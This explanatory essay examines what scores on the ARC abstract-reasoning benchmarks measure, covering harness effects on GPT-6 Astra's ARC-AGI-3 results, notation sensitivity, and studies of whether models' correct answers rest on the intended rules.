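Chollet regards intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires a new skill from limited experience. In ARC, the pairs are the experience and the rule is the skill. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so a stored answer to one puzzle doesn't solve another. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the puzzles draw on ideas Chollet considered close to innate in people, such as objects, number and basic geometry.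 Of the original 1,000 puzzles, 800 are public and 200 are reserved for private tests.

These precautions protect better against memorised answers than against practice on similar puzzles. A developer can train a model on the 800 public puzzles and computer-generated variants of them, and the model may then recognise types of rule that recur in the private puzzles.

ARC uses exact-match scoring, which counts an answer only if every cell is right. On a 10 by 10 grid, raising the share of correct cells from 99% to 99.9% would raise the score from 37% to 90% if errors were independent. Part of a jump on ARC could therefore come from more careful copying. Consistent with this, OpenAI's o3 was furthest behind people on puzzles that involve cleaning up a large grid (47% for o3, 89% for people) and furthest ahead on counting puzzles, where the answer is usually a small grid (80% for o3, 61% for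 people).

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

A 2024 competition offered $600,000 for a program that solved more than 85% of 100 private puzzles from the original benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1. The best entry solved about 54%. It used a language model with extra training on many altered copies of puzzles, and it continued to train during the test. Chollet and colleagues then tested o3-preview, an early version of o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers. o3-preview scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort, which Chollet called "a genuine breakthrough". People had averaged 64% on a public set of somewhat easier puzzles.

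The step from 54% to 88% reflects several differences. The o3-preview model wasn't eligible for the competition and took a different set of 100 puzzles. Reasoning effort alone accounts for 12 points. The type of model probably also mattered a lot. On a simpler set of ARC-style puzzles, Beger and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without a separate reasoning stage, got 14.6% right, while the finished o3 got 77.1%. But OpenAI trained the two models differently in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

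On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format, the best models scored 3.0% in May 2025, and the top score reached 92.5% in July 2026. GPT-5.2, which came out between those dates, solved about 23% of the public puzzles at medium effort when Beger and colleagues tested it. This suggests the rise came in stages, although the puzzles and settings weren't the same for all three scores.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games. The *Leaderboard* of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks, describes this as a change from "passive fluid intelligence" to adapting on the fly. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so a model that finishes a game with more actions gets less credit.

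The best score when ARC-AGI-3 was released was 0.50%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes this result as part of a "noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do.

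Developers have released newer models since then. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking on a Chinese technology news site, listed GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at the end of November. The ranking is based on users' votes in blind comparisons, so it doesn't show how these models score on ARC.

### One model, two harnesses

On the day of the 62.7% result, ARC Prize also reported 99.9% for the same model on the same set of games. The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The harness also determines how much information the model can keep from one move to the next.

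OpenAI had raised this issue in July. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action. It could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them off, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but the result fits what ARC Prize later measured for Astra.

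ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of harness. With the Standard harness, the same for every company's models, the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed for it. Astra's scores also depended on its reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
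| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The same model, Astra, scored from 17.5% to 99.9% with no change to its weights. In the Standard harness, more reasoning effort raised the score a lot, except that low effort did worse than none. With the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference, and Astra with no reasoning effort scored 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness.

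TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many accounts, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. That comparison credits the new model with a gain that came partly from the harness. Still, changing the model made a large difference in both setups. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, a gain of about 55 points. With retained reasoning and summaries, both at maximum effort, Sol scored 38.3% and Astra 98.6%, a gain of about 60 points, although Sol played the public games and Astra the set that ARC Prize doesn't publish. At maximum effort, the harness added another 36 points for Astra.

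Neither of OpenAI's changes gave the model any information about the games' rules, so Sol's 7.8% was a poor measure of whether it could work out a game. The harness kept discarding what Sol had worked out. ARC Prize still defends the Standard harness, partly because it allows fair comparisons between companies and partly because ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should manage with visible notes alone.

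Some of the evidence from the games Astra played suggests that it worked out their rules. It recorded objects, controls and plans in a compact code of its own, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two moving parts. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed them. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. A program that tried moves at random until something worked would need many more actions, and Astra could not have found solutions to unpublished games in public material. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that success on them amounts to general intelligence.

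### Practice with the notation

Models may also improve on ARC because developers train them on similar puzzles. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) cite reports that o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 were trained on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and they think other leading models probably were too. The private puzzles have different rules, so this isn't cheating, but a model can still adapt to features of the format that have nothing to do with abstract reasoning.

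One such feature is the notation. Most tests present a grid as rows of digits, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. The digits are arbitrary, so replacing every 3 with @ and every 4 with # leaves the puzzle unchanged. In a preliminary experiment, the 2025 team made such a replacement for all ten digits and tested GPT-5.2 twice on each version:

| Puzzles | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2% | 63.2% |
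| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5% | 13.5% |

Beger and colleagues conclude that the model had become too closely adapted to the digits. Punctuation marks might also be harder for a language model to read as cells of a grid, for instance because of how the text splits into tokens. Testing other sets of symbols, or the same digits assigned to different colours, would help separate these explanations. The model kept most of its ARC-AGI-1 score after the change, so familiarity with the digits can't explain the whole score.

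### The rules behind right answers

Beger and colleagues asked models to write down a rule along with each grid, to find out which rules led them to their answers. They used ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 tasks that Moskvichev and colleagues published in 2023, with 30 tasks for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at medium effort, with one attempt per task. For comparison, they used unpublished answers from people in the 2023 study, who had seen the puzzles as images.

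| Solver | Grids as digits | Grids as images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | 73.0% | – |

Judged only by correct answers, o3 did slightly better than people when the grids were given as digits, but it solved very few when they were given as images. Claude would have scored 72.5% instead of 60.2% if the team had accepted correct grids written in a different layout.

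The researchers sorted the rules into three groups. An intended rule captures the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule also fits all the demonstrations but uses a different pattern. An incorrect rule fails on at least one demonstration.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them in ascending order and return the second smallest. This rule fit the demonstrations and gave the right answer on the test grid, but only because of how the colours happened to be numbered. For a row coded 2, 5, 8, both rules give 5. If the middle colour were numbered 9 instead, making the row 2, 9, 8, the intended rule would give 9 and Claude's would give 8.

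The next table covers only right answers. The models read digits and could use Python, which lowered o3's score slightly, to 75.6%.

| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

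About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's, or 9% excluding rules that nobody could classify. Without Python, o3 scored 77.1%, and about 32% of its correct answers came with such a rule.

o3's lead over people disappears when a task counts only if the answer has both a correct grid and the intended rule. Multiplying o3's accuracy by its share of intended rules gives about 53% of tasks without Python and 55% with it. People met this standard on at least 54% of tasks, and on about 67% if their unclassified rules were like the others.

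With images, by contrast, the scores understated the models' competence. At its best setting, o3 produced the correct grid on 29.2% of tasks but the intended rule on 40.0%. Gemini produced the correct grid on only 5.8% of tasks but the intended rule on 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. In those cases, a model had found the rule but failed to apply it correctly.

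### How far to trust a written rule

The classification depends on human judgement. One team member classified each rule and another checked it. When four people independently classified 192 rules, pairs agreed on about 85% of them on average. This agreement is high enough to support a difference as large as 27% versus 7%, but not small differences between models.

A model's written rule may also differ from the method that produced its grid. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the grid in over 90% of cases for every model, but this doesn't show how the model reached the grid. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds, for example, didn't match its internal pathways. Similarly, a model could find a grid using several crude cues and then write a tidy rule that fits it. It could also use the intended idea and describe it clumsily in terms of rows and cells.

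The rules also varied between attempts. When the team ran 48 tasks three times, each model's rules fell into the same group all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases, though the overall share of rules in each group stayed stable. The results therefore describe a model's tendencies, not a fixed method for each puzzle.

The comparison with people is also incomplete, because the 2023 study did not collect the rules behind people's wrong answers, and nobody has tested whether people would use number patterns if they saw digits instead of colours. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the shares may not hold for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra. They still show that a model can score above the human average with a good deal of help from unintended patterns.

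### Whether an unintended rule is a valid one

One could reply that a rule which fits every demonstration and gives the right answer is a valid solution, even if the designers intended a different one. A few examples never determine a single rule. EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED, for instance, both fitted the training data for the bracket strings. Beger and colleagues partly agree, saying they don't consider unintended rules incorrect.

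Their data allow a check on how well such rules work, because a rule can fit the demonstrations and still fail on the test grid. Combining the accuracies with the shares of each kind of rule gives these approximate success rates for the models with digits and Python:

| Model | Right grid when the rule was intended | Right grid when the rule was unintended |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 54% |
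| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 36% |

All the rules in this table fit the demonstrations, but the unintended ones led to a correct grid only about half the time or less. Some of the gap may arise because models use unintended rules more often on harder puzzles, where they also make more mistakes. Even so, so many of the unintended rules came with wrong answers that most of them can't be defended as equally good alternatives to the designers' rules.

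The reply is stronger for the unintended rules that gave right answers. In one puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, the smallest rectangle that encloses it. This rule would have given the right answer on all three of the puzzle's test grids, so it is valid for that puzzle. But it would fail on a similar puzzle in which the bottom shape filled a larger share of its box than the top one. A right answer based on this rule is therefore no evidence that the model can tell which of two overlapping shapes is underneath.

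Chollet prefers rules that fit the demonstrations with a simple combination of basic ideas, such as objects and positions, over more complicated ones. That counts against some of o3's longer rules, one of which took five steps of trimming rows and columns to pick out a repeating pattern. But which rules are simple depends on the form of the input. "The middle one" is simple to a person looking at colours, who would make no sense of "the second smallest", but for a model that reads digits, sorting them may be just as simple.

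### Testing a rule in other ways

A model that has learned a puzzle's rule should be able to do more with it than fill in one grid. In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues tested this on the 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Each model had to write a program that carries out the rule, say which of five new input-output pairs follow it, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a transformed grid to a possible original. Writing a program is a stricter test than stating the rule in words, because researchers can run the program on hundreds of new grids.

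The five models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got between 63% and 89% of the ordinary grids right, but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. Part of this drop occurs because failing any one of the five tests fails the puzzle. But the models' rates of passing all five were 7 to 19 percentage points higher than if the results were independent, because easy puzzles tend to be easy on every test.

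To account for the effect of repeated testing, the team took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test. Giving it the five different tests once each exposed a failure 25.5% of the time, while giving it one kind of test five times exposed a failure 20.2% of the time. The difference is statistically significant but modest, so repeating any one test often enough reveals much of the unreliability.

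The team also reports that models contradict their own rules. When a model had written a correct program but made a mistake on another test, the program's output matched the mistaken answer only 21% of the time. A low figure is almost guaranteed, because a program that follows the right rule will rarely produce a wrong answer. But it does rule out the explanation that the model made these mistakes by consistently applying a different rule, which it had also written into the program.

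The models passed all five tests on only 1% to 8% of 50 new puzzles that the team made by hand. These puzzles were also harder for the models in the ordinary format, so the low pass rates may be due to unfamiliarity, difficulty or both. The team didn't measure how often people would pass all five tests.

The models ranked differently on the broader tests. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score on ordinary grids, 63.4%, but passed all five tests on 38.6% of the puzzles. MiniMax M2.5 scored 72.9% on ordinary grids but passed all five tests on only 20.6% of the puzzles, so a higher grid score doesn't guarantee a better grasp of the rules.

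### More test grids for each puzzle

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) used a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three demonstrations and ten test grids, so a rule that works by luck on one grid is likely to fail on another. The researchers tested only models with public weights and didn't examine written rules.

The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If the model had either known a puzzle's rule and applied it perfectly or solved none of its grids, it would have solved all ten in about 63% of the puzzles. If its chance of success had been the same on every grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1%. The actual 23% lies between these figures, which suggests that for many puzzles the model had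 a partial rule, or had the right rule but applied it unreliably. Faulty puzzles can't explain most of the failures, because the researchers checked every puzzle by hand and the models between them solved all ten grids in 69% of the puzzles.

Scores on these puzzles also jumped between model generations. The older Qwen3-32B got only 10.5% of the grids right, although it has more parameters than Qwen3.5-27B. Size therefore can't explain the rise, but the two models differ in too many other ways to identify the cause.

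The reasoning models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new puzzles. The original has been public since 2023, so some of the difference may come from exposure during training. The new puzzles may also be harder. In the counting puzzles, for example, the model has to draw the count as stripes over the input picture instead of as a separate bar.

Much simpler systems can do well with enough examples of each puzzle. Mondorf and colleagues trained a network with about 18 million weights, and no knowledge of language, on the demonstrations alone. With three demonstrations per puzzle, it got 17.6% of the test grids right. With 24, it got 77.4% right and solved all ten grids in 58% of the puzzles, more than any of the language models. It had eight times as many examples of each rule, so the higher score doesn't show that it is better at learning from a few cases, the ability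 Chollet wanted to measure. The result does show how far extra examples of the same puzzles can raise a score.

Mondorf and colleagues found some evidence of shared structure inside Qwen3.5-27B. They compared the model's internal activity after it had read the demonstrations of different puzzles. In 73% of comparisons in the middle layers (chance is 50%), activity was more similar for two puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, than for two that required different operations. The figure was still about 72% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. When they grouped puzzles by the benchmark's own concepts instead, it was 64.5%. The model thus seems to organise puzzles more by what happens to the objects than by the designers' concepts. The researchers haven't yet tested whether changing this internal activity changes the answers, so they can't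 say whether the model uses it to solve the puzzles.
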